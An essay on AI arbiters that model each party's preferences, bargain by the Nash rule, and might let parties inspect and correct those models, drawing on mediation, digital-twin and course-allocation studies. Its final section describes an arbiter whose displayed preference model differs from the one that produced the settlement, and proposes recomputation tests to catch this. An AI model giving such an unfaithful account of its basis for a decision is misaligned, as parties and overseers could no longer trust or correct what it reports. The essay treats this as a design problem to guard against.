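# Letting each party inspect and correct an AI arbiter's model of its preferences

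## How an AI arbiter turns models of the parties into a settlement

In arbitration, the parties settle a dispute outside the courts by giving it to someone they both accept, whose decision binds them. In mediation, a third person helps the parties talk and may suggest terms, but either side can refuse. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) cites more than ten thousand cases and close to 16 billion dollars in claims for the international division of the American Arbitration Association in 2022.

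An AI arbiter models what each party wants, simulates the bargain they would strike, and announces the result as a binding settlement. This kind of arbiter looks for a trade that leaves everyone better off than no deal would. By contrast, the American Arbitration Association says, in a figure Peitler quotes, that its human arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 percent of cases.

If the arbiter's model of one party is wrong, the settlement may be wrong too, and the party may never learn why. One possible safeguard is to show each party the arbiter's model of its interests, let the party object and correct it, and then recompute the settlement. Nobody appears to have built a system that does all of this. The evidence comes from neighbouring fields, none of which quite matches this case: AI-assisted arbitration, AI agents that trade on someone's behalf, matching markets such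 as those that assign pupils to schools, research on how software models its users, and bargaining theory.

### From interview to settlement

A party is a person or organisation whose interests the arbiter represents and whom the settlement binds. Writers on software agents often say "principal" instead. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents that answer to different people, uses the word for anyone an agent acts for and is accountable to. When principals conflict and none has authority over the others, they have three options under the protocol: agree among themselves, apply a policy they settled beforehand, or go to an arbiter they have all accepted.

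An arbiter first learns what each party wants through questions, interviews or data, a step called elicitation. It then builds a preference model, a record of the party's wants. This model must include how the party trades one issue against another, because a settlement nearly always gives a party less of one thing for more of another. The simplest way to record these tradeoffs is with weights, numbers that show how much each issue matters and that here add up to 100. The arbiter values an offer to a party as a weighted sum, multiplying each issue's weight by how well the party does on that issue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding the results. Research on automated negotiation generally works this way, according to *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026). The format is convenient, but it makes the strong assumption that the value of one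 issue doesn't depend on the outcome of another, so it can't represent a party who wants the house only if the garden comes with it.

The preference model must also include the party's fallback, which is what the party would get without a settlement. Bargaining theorists call this the disagreement point. A tenant who has another flat to move to has a better fallback than one who would be homeless, and can hold out for more.

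The arbiter next simulates a bargain between the parties, a step that Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call "virtual bargaining" in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They start from contractualism, the view that people who want different things can find out what to do by asking what they would agree to under fair conditions. Convening everyone is slow and expensive, so they propose that AI systems approximate the agreement. The fullest form of virtual bargaining models each bargainer using all of that party's particular interests and values. Simpler versions fill in unknown or unimportant details with "reasonable priors", which are guesses about what such a person probably wants. The negotiation itself can be an exchange between simulated bargainers or a single calculation.

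Levine and colleagues assess each method of reaching a decision by how much computation it needs and how much effort it takes to get information from people. A more demanding method is worth using only when the expected improvement in the agreement outweighs the extra computation and effort. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the arbiter's record of a party's preferences may be partly guesswork, and that the designer may have deliberately chosen to guess because asking more questions took too much effort.

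The arbiter's output is a settlement, or a provisional settlement if the arbiter lets the parties see it before it becomes final.

### The Nash bargaining rule

There are usually many agreements that would leave both parties better off than their fallbacks, so the arbiter needs a rule for picking one. The best-known rule goes back to the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. It selects the settlement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. For two parties A and B, where $u_A(s)$ is the value of settlement $s$ to A and $d_A$ is A's fallback, the rule is:

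$$\max_{s}\; \bigl(u_A(s) - d_A\bigr)\,\bigl(u_B(s) - d_B\bigr)$$

With more parties, the product has more factors, as in the general formula in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026). The arbiter considers only settlements that leave no party below its fallback. Because the gains are multiplied rather than added, a settlement that gives one party nothing beyond its fallback scores zero, however well the others do.

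To illustrate the rule, suppose Ana and Ben must share two goods, X and Y, and can divide each in any proportion. Ana's true weights are 70 for X and 30 for Y, while Ben's are 40 for X and 60 for Y. If they fail to settle, both get nothing, so both fallbacks are 0. Assume for now that the arbiter's models match all of these values.

| Division | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
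| Half of each good to each | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| All of Y to Ana, all of X to Ben | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| All of X to Ana, all of Y to Ben | 70 | 60 | 4,200 |
| As above, but Ana gives Ben a tenth of X | 63 | 64 | 4,032 |
| As above, but Ben gives Ana a tenth of Y | 73 | 54 | 3,942 |

The third division has the highest product. It gives Ana all of X, worth 70 to her, and Ben all of Y, worth 60 to him. We can use calculus to check that no other division does better. If we move a little of X from Ana to Ben, Ana loses 70 points and Ben gains 40 per unit of X, so the product changes at a rate of 40 × 70 − 70 × 60 = −1,400. If we instead move a little of Y from Ben to Ana, the product also falls, at a rate of 30 × 60 − 60 × 70 = −2,400. Because each party's total is a weighted sum, the product has no separate peaks, so a division that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

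The settlement depends on the parties' fallbacks as well as their weights. If Ben had an outside offer worth 30 points to him, the rule would move an eighth of X from Ana to Ben. Ana would then get 61.25 points and Ben 65, even though both still valued X and Y as before.

The Nash rule is popular partly because of how Nash derived it. He wrote down a few conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only this rule meets them all. Peitler remarks that in arbitration these conditions could be read as traits one would want in an arbitrator. The arbitrator wastes nothing, treats parties in identical positions identically, and does not change the decision when someone removes an option it would not have picked anyway. The result also does not depend on the scale on which either party states its preferences. That last condition is useful because an AI arbiter has no good way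 to tell whether 70 of Ana's points amount to more satisfaction than 60 of Ben's, and the Nash rule does not require it to.

The other prominent rule, Kalai–Smorodinsky, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For Ana and Ben, it would move one eleventh of X to Ben and leave each with about 63.6. Peitler prefers a third rule, relative utilitarianism, which rescales each party's values to run from 0 at the fallback to 1 at its best outcome and then maximises the sum. When two parties claim a single indivisible item, the Nash rule prescribes a coin toss and ranks it above giving the item to either claimant outright. Peitler objects that no rational decision-maker would value the randomness for its own sake. This objection does not apply to Ana and Ben, whose goods are divisible, and relative utilitarianism gives them the same division as Nash. In other disputes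 the choice between these two rules would change the outcome, and a party with a perfectly accurate preference model could still have grounds to complain about the rule.

### What a party loses when the bargain is simulated

In a live negotiation, a party can respond when the other side misunderstands what it wants. If Ben offers Ana most of Y because he thinks she likes it, she can tell him he is wrong, explain why she needs X, or leave. Ben also learns something about her from each of these responses.

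Ana does not take part in a simulated bargain. The arbiter uses its record of her weights to work out whether she would accept an offer. If the record is wrong, the error carries into that prediction, and a deal that is poor for her appears good in the calculation. Because she cannot object, explain herself or walk away while the terms are being set, the error goes unchallenged unless someone shows her the model.

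In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the interviews became instructions for each person's AI agent. The agents bargained with one another for a week without going back to their humans for approval. They struck 186 deals in the version of the market whose deals were carried out, and the employees later exchanged the actual goods. The agents made separate bargains with no central arbiter, but the process still led from interviews to agreed terms, as it would with an arbiter. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one man ended up buying the same snowboard he already owned. His agent had his taste right, which Anthropic found a bit uncanny, but it lacked the information that he already had that snowboard. He could have supplied this in a sentence if asked before the deal closed. Anthropic adds that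 the lack of human involvement does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy such agents.

A legal scholar writing for the Oxford Law Blogs argues that AI will end negotiation as a back-and-forth between poorly informed people, because the parties will know more, spend less on the process, and see more clearly which terms both could accept. That seems plausible for facts about the market, but less so for facts about the parties, which emerge partly through the back-and-forth.

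Levine and colleagues do not want simulation everywhere either. They think actual bargaining between people matters most in new situations where several parties need a definitive agreement, and a binding settlement of a particular dispute often fits that description. They leave open how an AI system should bring people back in once it has started simulating them. One way is to show each party its preference model, which takes much less effort than a full negotiation. *MPAC* similarly argues that, for AI agents in general, every principal should be able to verify afterwards who decided what and on what basis.

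A party that has seen its model can request a correction or offer a rebuttal. A correction is a change to the party's own preference model, such as "my weight on X is 70 and you have 45". A rebuttal is either a reasoned objection to how the arbiter represented the party or an answer to a correction that another party has requested. Together, these restore the party's chance to object and explain, but not its power to walk away.

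### How near existing systems come

The closest experiment on using both sides' preferences is a study of mediation, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026). In it, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer who believed he had received the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued over a refund, the negative review each had posted about the other, and apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues according to how much each mattered to them, and part of their pay depended on getting what they had prioritized. The buyer was always an AI model whose priorities were fixed, with 57 points on the refund. Some sellers had no mediator, some had a human recruited online with no professional training, and some had an AI mediator. After each message, a small model rated the need for the AI mediator to step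 in from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, a larger model wrote to the parties.

Both the human and AI mediators could see both sides' weights, but the AI mediator suggested a trade at 38 percent of the points where it could have spoken, against 7 percent for the humans. It is less clear whether this produced better deals. Trades are easier to find when the two sides' weights differ more, so the study tested whether the AI mediator's advantage over human mediators grew with that difference. For the two sides' combined points it did, but the effect was only marginally significant (p = .056). The effect was significant for sellers' points but not for buyers'. Talks broke down in 47 percent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a human, differences that could easily be due to chance (p = .53). By the study's own measure, which used a language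 model to rate emotion, negative feeling among sellers fell after the AI mediator spoke but did not fall significantly after a human did.

There is some evidence that a language model given both preference models will look for the right kind of trade, but rather weak evidence that people end up better off. The study also leaves out the two things that make an AI arbiter worrying. The mediator had little to infer, because the sellers stated their own weights, and it could only suggest settlements, not impose them. Someone walked away in 87 of the 164 disputes, an option that a binding settlement would remove. Hale and Gratch say that an AI mediator must not impose a solution, because self-determination is central to mediation.

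When the sellers stated their preferences again after the dispute, the new rankings agreed only moderately with the old ones (an average correlation of .58), which matters for any settlement built on such numbers. Either the argument changed what the sellers wanted or their first answers were rough, and the study cannot show which.

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) addresses the other step, modeling the person. It defines a good representative in a group decision as one that leads to outcomes worth the same to the participants as those the real person would have brought about. The representative doesn't have to be an exact copy, since much of what people say makes no difference to the result. The same standard applies to a settlement. An arbiter that recorded Ana's weights as 65 and 35 would have her slightly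 wrong but would still divide the goods correctly.

Jarrett and colleagues used data from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might all accept, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write a person's criticism for them, given their opinion and the draft, and tested the models on people and questions absent from the training data. When the trained models replaced one member or the whole group, the revised statements scored about as well as those based on the real criticisms, while models without this training did clearly worse.

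The scores came from another model that predicts how far each participant would agree, and no participant judged the statements written with their stand-in's help. The authors concede that human endorsement is the firmest test of a representative, and say they built theirs for simulation and do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability in decisions. A sample they print shows why it would help to ask the person. One person supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model kept this reservation, but the smaller one left it out and wrote that it agreed with the draft, which it said captured the nuances well.

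In the same experiment, Jarrett and colleagues also had a large language model compare the revised statements based on stand-ins' criticisms with those based on the real criticisms. When a stand-in replaced only one member of the group, the model rated the two sets of statements about equally close whether or not the stand-in was trained. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tended to disregard criticisms that were out of line with the rest. But the replaced person's predicted agreement still dropped clearly when the stand-in was untrained. A settlement can therefore look much the same to an outsider and still serve a badly represented person worse, and that person is the most likely to notice the problem.

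Neither study let people inspect a model of themselves, correct it and get a new result. Whether that would work depends on whether people can find the errors and whether they correct them honestly. Ana would have to notice an error in the record of her weights, or in a description of that record. Once she has seen a provisional settlement, she may also be able to improve her share with a strategic correction, one that misstates her preferences. The Nash rule does not rule this out, because a theorem in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) shows that it is not strategy-proof. A rule is strategy-proof if no party can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

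## Where the arbiter's model of a party goes wrong

Even when no one lies, a preference model can be wrong because the party answered badly or the AI guessed where it had no answer. Some of these errors do surprisingly little harm, while others ruin the settlement for both sides.

### Wrong weights

Suppose the arbiter records Ana's weights as 35 for X and 65 for Y, when they are really 70 and 30, and has everything else right. On this record Ana cares more about Y than Ben does, so the Nash rule starts by giving Y to her and X to him. It can then raise the product by moving some of Y to Ben. If it moves a fraction $t$, the product is

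$$65(1-t)\,(40+60t)$$

which peaks at $t = 1/6$. Ben ends up with all of X and one sixth of Y, worth 50 to him. Ana gets five sixths of Y, which the arbiter values at about 54 for her but which is truly worth 25.

With correct weights Ana would have had 70 points and Ben 60, so the error leaves her 45 points worse off and him 10. Ben loses because he receives mostly the good he cares less about. So he has a selfish reason to want Ana's record corrected, though he may not know it.

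The error doesn't show in the arbiter's own figures, because 54 against 50 looks like a reasonable split. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for invented users, makes the general point that "an agreement does not certify faithful representation".

The size of an error in the weights is a poor predictor of the harm it does. Any recorded weight on X of 50 or more produces the right division, so the arbiter could be off by 20 points without doing harm. Between 40 and 50, Ana keeps X and also gets a little of Y, at Ben's expense. Below 40, the arbiter swaps the goods and Ana drops to 25 points, however far below 40 the recorded weight is.

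This makes it hard to interpret the closest experiment on how well an AI infers what a party wants. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) studied pre-mediation, the private talk a mediator has with each side before the sides meet. They asked 38 students to play a roommate in a dispute over chores, quiet hours and guests. For eight to ten minutes, 20 of the students talked with an AI system and 18 with a professional human mediator. One part of the AI system only estimated the student's priorities and state of mind. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight, was 0.61, against 0.95 for the human mediators. The AI's estimates also improved as the conversation went on.

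That is encouraging, but the figure covers 11 quantities, including the student's emotional state and how competitive they were, so it doesn't show that the AI was better at weights in particular. The study also used a single scenario with students playing a part, and it stopped before any negotiation, so we can't tell whether an error of 0.61 would have changed a deal.

### A wrong fallback

Now suppose the arbiter has Ana's weights right but doesn't know that she has an outside offer worth 50 points to her. It records her fallback as 0 and gives her X, worth 70. Had it known about the offer, it would have maximised

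$$(70+30t-50)\cdot 60(1-t)$$

where $t$ is the share of Y that Ben gives up. This again peaks at $t = 1/6$, so Ana would have had 75 and Ben 50.

Ana loses 5 points through this error and Ben gains 10. The wrong weights left both of them worse off, but the missed fallback benefits Ben, so he has no reason to point it out. If Ana's outside offer were worth 72, the arbiter's settlement of 70 would even bind her to less than she could have had by refusing to deal.

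An interviewer can easily miss a fallback, because a conversation about what someone wants may not cover what they would do if they didn't get it. In Bergen and Kraus's first experiment, the AI mediator followed an eight-phase script that covered preferences, trade-offs, feelings and relationships but had no phase on what the student would do if the talks failed. The researchers added a question about backup plans in a second study to make the AI less flattering, rather than to measure fallbacks.

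A party may also have to forecast what its fallback is worth. If Ana's fallback is to sue, its value is her chance of winning times the likely award, less her costs, and she may be too hopeful about all three. Her own figure could then be further from the truth than the arbiter's.

### An issue nobody asked about

Say Ana needs X for a job that starts on Monday, and X is useless to her after that. The arbiter asked how much she wanted X but never asked when. It awards her X with delivery in a month and credits her with 70 points, even though she gets nothing of value. Ben might have been happy to hand X over at once, at no loss to himself. The arbiter missed this concession because it didn't ask about timing, and no adjustment to the weights on X and Y could have revealed it. A similar problem arose in Project Deal, where one man's agent bought him a snowboard he already owned.

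Designers can guard against a mediator skipping a topic more easily than against their own failure to think of it. Bergen and Kraus gave their system a second AI that reviewed each message before the student saw it, and told it to stop the mediator from closing the conversation if it had skipped chores, guests or quiet hours altogether. That check works only for topics on the list. A student who cared mainly about the heating would have had to raise it unprompted, and the list of topics to track had no place for it.

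### The right order with the wrong strength

A record can rank a party's preferences correctly but misstate their strength. This is harmless in the original example, because Ana and Ben want different things and any record that puts X first for Ana gives the right answer. It matters when they want the same thing. Suppose Ben also prefers X, with weights of 60 for X and 40 for Y, and Ana's true weights are 70 and 30. The Nash rule then gives Ana five sixths of X, worth about 58 to her, and leaves Ben with a share worth 50 to him. If the arbiter instead records Ana's weights as 55 and 45, she still appears to prefer X, but less strongly than Ben does. The rule then gives her all of Y and only one eleventh of X, a share worth about 36 by her true weights.

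People find it hard to report how strongly they hold their preferences, even when they speak for themselves. The best evidence comes from *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016), which tested a new way of allocating courses at the Wharton business school. Each student states how much each course is worth to them, and a computer uses those values to buy the best timetable the student can afford with a budget of play money. In the test, 132 students had ten minutes to score 25 courses from 1 to 100, and they could add or subtract points for taking two particular courses together. The computer valued a timetable by adding up the points, much as an arbiter adds up weights.

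The students then compared up to 19 pairs of complete timetables and said which one in each pair they preferred. Budish and Kessler treated these choices as the students' true preferences and checked the reported scores against them. The scores correctly predicted 84 percent of 1,661 choices, and 92 percent of those where the student felt strongly. Three quarters of the students contradicted their own scores at least once, but large contradictions were rare.

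The main problem was that the scores did not accurately capture how strongly students preferred one course to another. The scores were 21 percentage points more likely to contradict a student's choice between two timetables when the answer depended on how far apart the course scores were than when the order of the courses was enough to settle it. Part of that gap arose because the timetables' totals were closer in those comparisons, but 15 points remained after the researchers accounted for this.

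These mistakes affected the outcome. Based on the reported scores, 79 students should have preferred their timetable from the new system and 35 their timetable from the old one. When the researchers asked the students directly, only 56 preferred the new timetable and 42 preferred the old. Wharton adopted the new system anyway, and trained students in how to think about strength of preference.

Wharton staff also suspected that some students wanted at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday, which the form's scores couldn't express. Contradictions in the experiment were indeed more common when only the lower-scoring timetable had a class on each of those days, but just 15 contradictions fit that description. Making the form more expressive would help only if students used the added options, and the typical student never used the existing option to say that two courses clashed or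 went well together.

The students had no opponent and no AI interpreting their answers, so the study isolates the errors people make on their own. Those errors may be larger than they would be in a real dispute, since the students worked quickly and their answers didn't affect their actual courses. An AI interviewer might help people express the strength of their preferences better, or it might add its own mistakes.

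### Gaps the AI fills with its own default

If Ana has said nothing about Y, an arbiter still needs a number for it. A language model will readily supply one, perhaps based on what people of her age and occupation tend to want. Once that number is in the record, it looks just like one Ana gave. Levine and colleagues fill such gaps deliberately, using "reasonable priors".

Much of the evidence on how accurate such guesses are comes from digital twins, which are AI models that receive information about a real person and then answer questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the twins with those people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1, based on how close the twin's answer was to the person's on the scale in question. The twins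 averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at only about 0.20. On average, the twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were copying.

An error like this is especially bad for bargaining, because gains from trade come from differences between the parties. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In the extreme case, an arbiter that gave Ana and Ben identical default weights would have no reason to give X to her and Y to him. Splitting both goods equally would look as good as any other division, and with that split each would get 50 points, instead of 70 for Ana and 60 for Ben.

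More recent results are better. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also surveyed them. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for its main simulations. With both the interview and the survey answers, the model matched the person's answer on 72.8 percent of the social survey questions the researchers had held back. With demographic details alone, it matched 60.4 percent, barely more than always choosing the most common answer would. The fuller simulations also matched the person more often than they matched the impersonal model, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found.

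The newer model may explain some of this, but I suspect the difference in questions explains a good deal. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. Their questions covered new topics, whereas Park and colleagues partly used survey answers to predict other survey answers. A dispute over particular goods seems more like the new topics.

In Park and colleagues' study, the test closest to bargaining was a set of five games in which people made choices about real money, such as how much to share with someone else. The two-hour interview clearly improved the record of people's opinions, but it didn't help predict these choices. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 with the interview and surveys, 0.27 with demographic details alone, and 0.28 when guessing that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated choices were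 also closer to those of a purely self-interested player than people's real choices were.

The study's interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions, and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the rest, the model presumably had to rely on what people in general are like. Many of its answers were still right, so an arbiter shouldn't necessarily refuse to guess. But a party shown only a number can't tell whether it was a guess.

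People with unusual preferences probably fare worst, because an arbiter's model may drift towards the average, which does the most damage to the parties furthest from it. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The answers weren't consistently better than those produced without the posts, and they often stayed near the middle for people with very high or very low scores. However, these were older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and they had little evidence to work from.

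Some systems already turn such guesses into weights. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built twins of shoppers from their Reddit posts, had the twins choose between pairs of computer monitors, and calculated from the choices how much each feature mattered. They report that the twins predicted real users' preferences with 87.73 percent accuracy. They prompted the twins to infer a likely preference where the posts contained nothing relevant, so the weights can mix what a shopper wrote with what the model inferred.

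If the AI asks only when it is unsure, the party has fewer questions to answer, but the AI can still be wrong when it is confident. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a twin that answered survey questions only when its confidence passed 75 percent and passed the other 48.9 percent back to the person. The answers it kept were still off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale.

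### A preference that has since changed

Ana may have told the arbiter in March that X was worth 70 to her because she needed it for work, and then changed jobs in May. The arbiter recorded the value correctly, but the record is wrong by the time the arbiter uses it, and nothing in the model would show that.

Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again after two weeks, and people repeated their earlier answers only 79.5 percent of the time. Hale and Gratch saw similar drift in their sellers' priorities, in a setting closer to arbitration. In both studies, a real change of mind looks the same as a careless answer. Whatever the cause, a perfect copy of someone's answers from two weeks ago would fail to match their current answers on about one question in five, and disputes can last much longer than that.

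### Preferences that people form when asked

So far we have assumed that Ana has true weights for the record to match. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a reason to doubt that people always do. In experiments that began around 1970, they offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so the bet they seemed to prefer depended on whether they were asked for a choice or a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic later argued that people often have no stored preference to look up. They construct one in response to the question, and the form of the question affects the result.

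If that is right, Ana might give X 60 points when an arbiter asks her to divide 100, but choose as if X were worth 75 when it offers her a series of packages. Neither answer need be a mistake. Budish and Kessler treated students' choices between two timetables as the truth and their scores as possibly wrong, but some of the contradictions they found may have arisen because the two ways of asking produced different preferences. Even the choices were not completely stable. When 115 students were given the same comparison twice, with the two timetables swapped on the screen, 17 changed their answer. Some of them may have been indifferent, since the form had no way to say so.

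The interviewer can also affect the preferences a party reports. Bergen and Kraus asked students to rate how important each issue was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after the conversation. The ratings rose by an average of 0.20 among students who talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 among those who talked to a human. The AI also affirmed students' statements about twice as often as the humans did, and the researchers suspect that this hardened the students' positions. With about 20 people in each group, I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers. But if an arbiter's manner hardens people's positions, it would be recording preferences that it helped to create.

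This is a serious problem for the idea of a "correct" preference model, but it doesn't apply to every error. If Ana needs X by Monday and the arbiter never asked, its record is wrong on any theory of preference. If she has an outside offer, the value she puts on it may be partly constructed, but an arbiter that records no offer has made a factual mistake.

Constructed weights aren't arbitrary either. Suppose Ana's weight on X varies between 39 and 41 depending on how someone asks. The Nash rule will then switch between two quite different divisions, one that gives her X with some of Y and one that gives her only five sixths of Y. But at those weights she values both at about 50, so it matters little to her which she gets. If instead every reasonable way of asking puts her weight somewhere between 60 and 75, a record of 35 is wrong even though no single number is right. A party whose answers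 range from 35 to 70 is a harder case, because it may have no settled preference for the arbiter to find, and more accurate inference won't produce one.

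## What a party can be shown, and whether it is what the arbiter used

Ana can object only to what the arbiter shows her. The earlier record reverses her weights to 35 for X and 65 for Y, with a fallback of 0, and so gets her only five sixths of Y. The arbiter could present this record in at least five ways.

| Display | What Ana would see |
|---|---|
| Table of weights and fallback | X: 35. Y: 65. Without a deal: 0. |
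| Prose profile | "Ana mainly wants Y. She would like X too, but can manage without it. She has no other offer." |
| Predicted choices | "We think you would take 60 percent of Y over all of X." |
| Negotiation record | "Your negotiator asked for all of Y, offered Ben all of X, then gave up a sixth of Y." |
| Sensitivity report | "Your settlement is the same for any weight on X below 40. From 50 upwards you would get all of X and none of Y." |

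Any of these could alert Ana to the reversed weights, though the sensitivity report does so only indirectly. They differ more on other errors.

The table is compact, and Ana can easily spot a missing fallback in it because she knows that her outside offer is worth more than 0. But it has no row for anything the arbiter never asked about, such as her need to have X by Monday. Ana must also judge whether 55 or 70 is the right number, and the Wharton students in Budish and Kessler's experiment were bad at that kind of judgement. A column giving the source of each number would at least separate her own answers from the arbiter's guesses. Some software already stores this distinction without showing it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a "general user model", built from a person's conversations and computer activity, that keeps factual observations apart from inferences and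 silently passes the inferences to AI assistants.

A prose profile can include conditions that a list of weights can't, such as "wants X only if it arrives by Monday". If the profile describes Ana's situation, she may also notice that it leaves out her new job. But prose conveys the strength of a preference poorly. "Ana prefers X to Y" is true whether her weight on X is 55 or 70, and in the earlier case where Ben also preferred X, that difference left her about 22 points worse off.

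Ana can judge the choices that the arbiter predicts from its numbers more easily than the numbers themselves. In that same case, an arbiter that had recorded 55 and 45 would predict that she would take all of Y over two thirds of X, and she would know this was wrong. The arbiter has to choose its questions well, though. If it asks her to choose between a share of X and all of Y, her answer reveals the error only when the share is between 43 and 82 percent. Both sets of weights lead her to choose Y below that range and X above it. A prediction that she would accept a quarter of X rather than have no deal would similarly reveal that her outside offer is missing from the arbiter's model.

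Ana could see from a negotiation transcript that her simulated negotiator conceded what she wanted most in its opening offer. She might also notice that it never mentioned her outside offer when Ben pressed for more. But the transcript is evidence of how the arbiter reached the settlement only if the simulated exchange produced it. If a single calculation did, a language model could still easily write a plausible dialogue to match the result. A transcript also reveals something about Ben.

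The sensitivity report helps Ana decide which entries to check. On her record, a small error in the weight on X makes no difference, but even a one-point error in the fallback matters: each extra 10 points, up to about 20, would let her keep another thirteenth of Y. But a report that changes one entry at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. Suppose the arbiter had recorded a weight of 70 on X and a fallback of 0, when the true values were 55 and 30. Correcting either entry alone would change nothing, but correcting both would give Ana two ninths of Y in addition to X. The report would also show a dishonest party which false claim would benefit it.

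None of the five reliably reveals the Monday deadline. Describing outcomes as they would actually happen probably has the best chance of doing so. If Ana is shown a prediction that she would take "all of X, delivered next month" over all of Y, she will see the delivery date.

### Scrutable and negotiated models

Computer scientists worked on displays like these long before language models, mostly for teaching software. Such software keeps a model of each student, including what the student seems to know, and uses it to adapt lessons. Judy Kay argued that students should be able to examine these models. Her *Learner Control* calls a model scrutable if its owner can see both its contents and the processes that led to its conclusions. Her group's models recorded where each piece of information came from. Kay's *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001) describes how a reader of a personalised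 newspaper could then find out that it had picked a film story because of her past ratings.

Several of her proposals would suit an arbiter. She wanted an overview for people who would never read a large model in full, a detailed view for those who would, and help with unfamiliar terms. She also wanted users to run what-if experiments by changing the model, watching how the software then behaves, and undoing the change. In effect, the user produces a sensitivity report by hand. To deal with users who enter false information, she proposed storing what a person volunteered separately from what the software had observed.

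These ideas proved hard to put into practice. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes Tutor3, an online course from the same university whose model of a student consisted only of answers to a short questionnaire. A link at the bottom of each adapted page opened an explanation that showed the text added because of the student's answers in green and the text removed because of them in red. Three of the five testers needed help finding the link. Once they reached the explanation, they could generally follow it, but one never worked out how to change the answers. An arbiter's model of a party would be harder to understand than a set of questionnaire answers.

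*Did I Say What I Think I Said, and Do You Agree* (Bull and Pain, 1995) describes a system in which the student and the software could each give reasons for their own assessment of what the student knew and dispute the other's. In a preliminary evaluation, students were willing to inspect the software's model of their knowledge and challenged it when they disagreed. *Mr. Collins* (Bull, Pain and Brna, 1995) applied jointly built student models to language learning.

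Arguments of this kind are easier to settle in teaching than in arbitration. Teaching software can set an exercise and check whether the student gets it right. An arbiter can offer Ana a choice between two packages, but if she has a reason to answer falsely, it can't independently check how much she wants X. Arguing also helps the student reflect on what they do and don't understand, which Bull and Pain considered more important than the model's accuracy.

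### When the display and the result come apart

Tutor3 chose its text by looking up the answers it displayed, so students could be confident they were seeing what the software used. With a language model, this is no longer guaranteed. An AI arbiter might read Ana's interview, decide on a settlement, and only afterwards write a summary of her wishes.

A display is faithful if it shows what produced the settlement, even if that is wrong about the party. Suppose Ana's weights are 70 and 30, but the arbiter used 35 and 65. A faithful display shows 35 and 65, and Ana can correct them. An unfaithful display might show 70 and 30 beside a settlement that gives her five sixths of Y. She would approve the record, and the bad settlement would then appear to have been checked.

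The safest design is to have the language model fill in the table and a fixed formula compute the settlement from the table alone. The table then shows exactly what the settlement was based on, although the arbiter's explanation of why it wrote 35 may not reflect how it chose that number. If the language model also does the bargaining, someone needs to test whether it actually uses the table the parties are shown.

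One way to test whether the arbiter used the displayed models is to recompute the settlement from them alone, without the interviews. Suppose Ana's model gives 70 to X and 30 to Y, and Ben's gives 40 to X and 60 to Y. The Nash rule then awards Ana all of X. If the arbiter had instead awarded her five sixths of Y, something outside the displayed models must have affected the result. The test needs both parties' models, so an independent checker may have to run it. A language model can also give different answers on different runs, so the checker should repeat the calculation.

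A display can pass this test and still be wrong about what the arbiter used. A displayed weight of 60 on X would pass even if the arbiter had used 90, because both give Ana the same division. The checker should also edit one entry at a time and see whether the division changes as the display implies. Raising Ana's recorded weight on X from 35 to 38 should change nothing. Raising it to 45 should give her all of X and one eleventh of Y, and raising it to 70 should give her all of X and none of Y. The edit to 38 is as informative as the others, because a language model might shift the division toward any party that complained, whatever the complaint. The checker should also confirm that editing Ana's weights does not change her recorded fallback.

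### What explanations and readable profiles predict

Researchers use a similar test on language models' explanations of their own answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model answers a question, for example about a patient in a heart disease dataset, and explains its answer. A second model reads the explanation and predicts what the first would answer about a related case with some details changed. If the explanation makes the prediction more accurate, it contains information about how the first model behaves. Explanations improved the predictions for every model the study evaluated, and the models' explanations of themselves seemed to contain information that an outside observer could not get.

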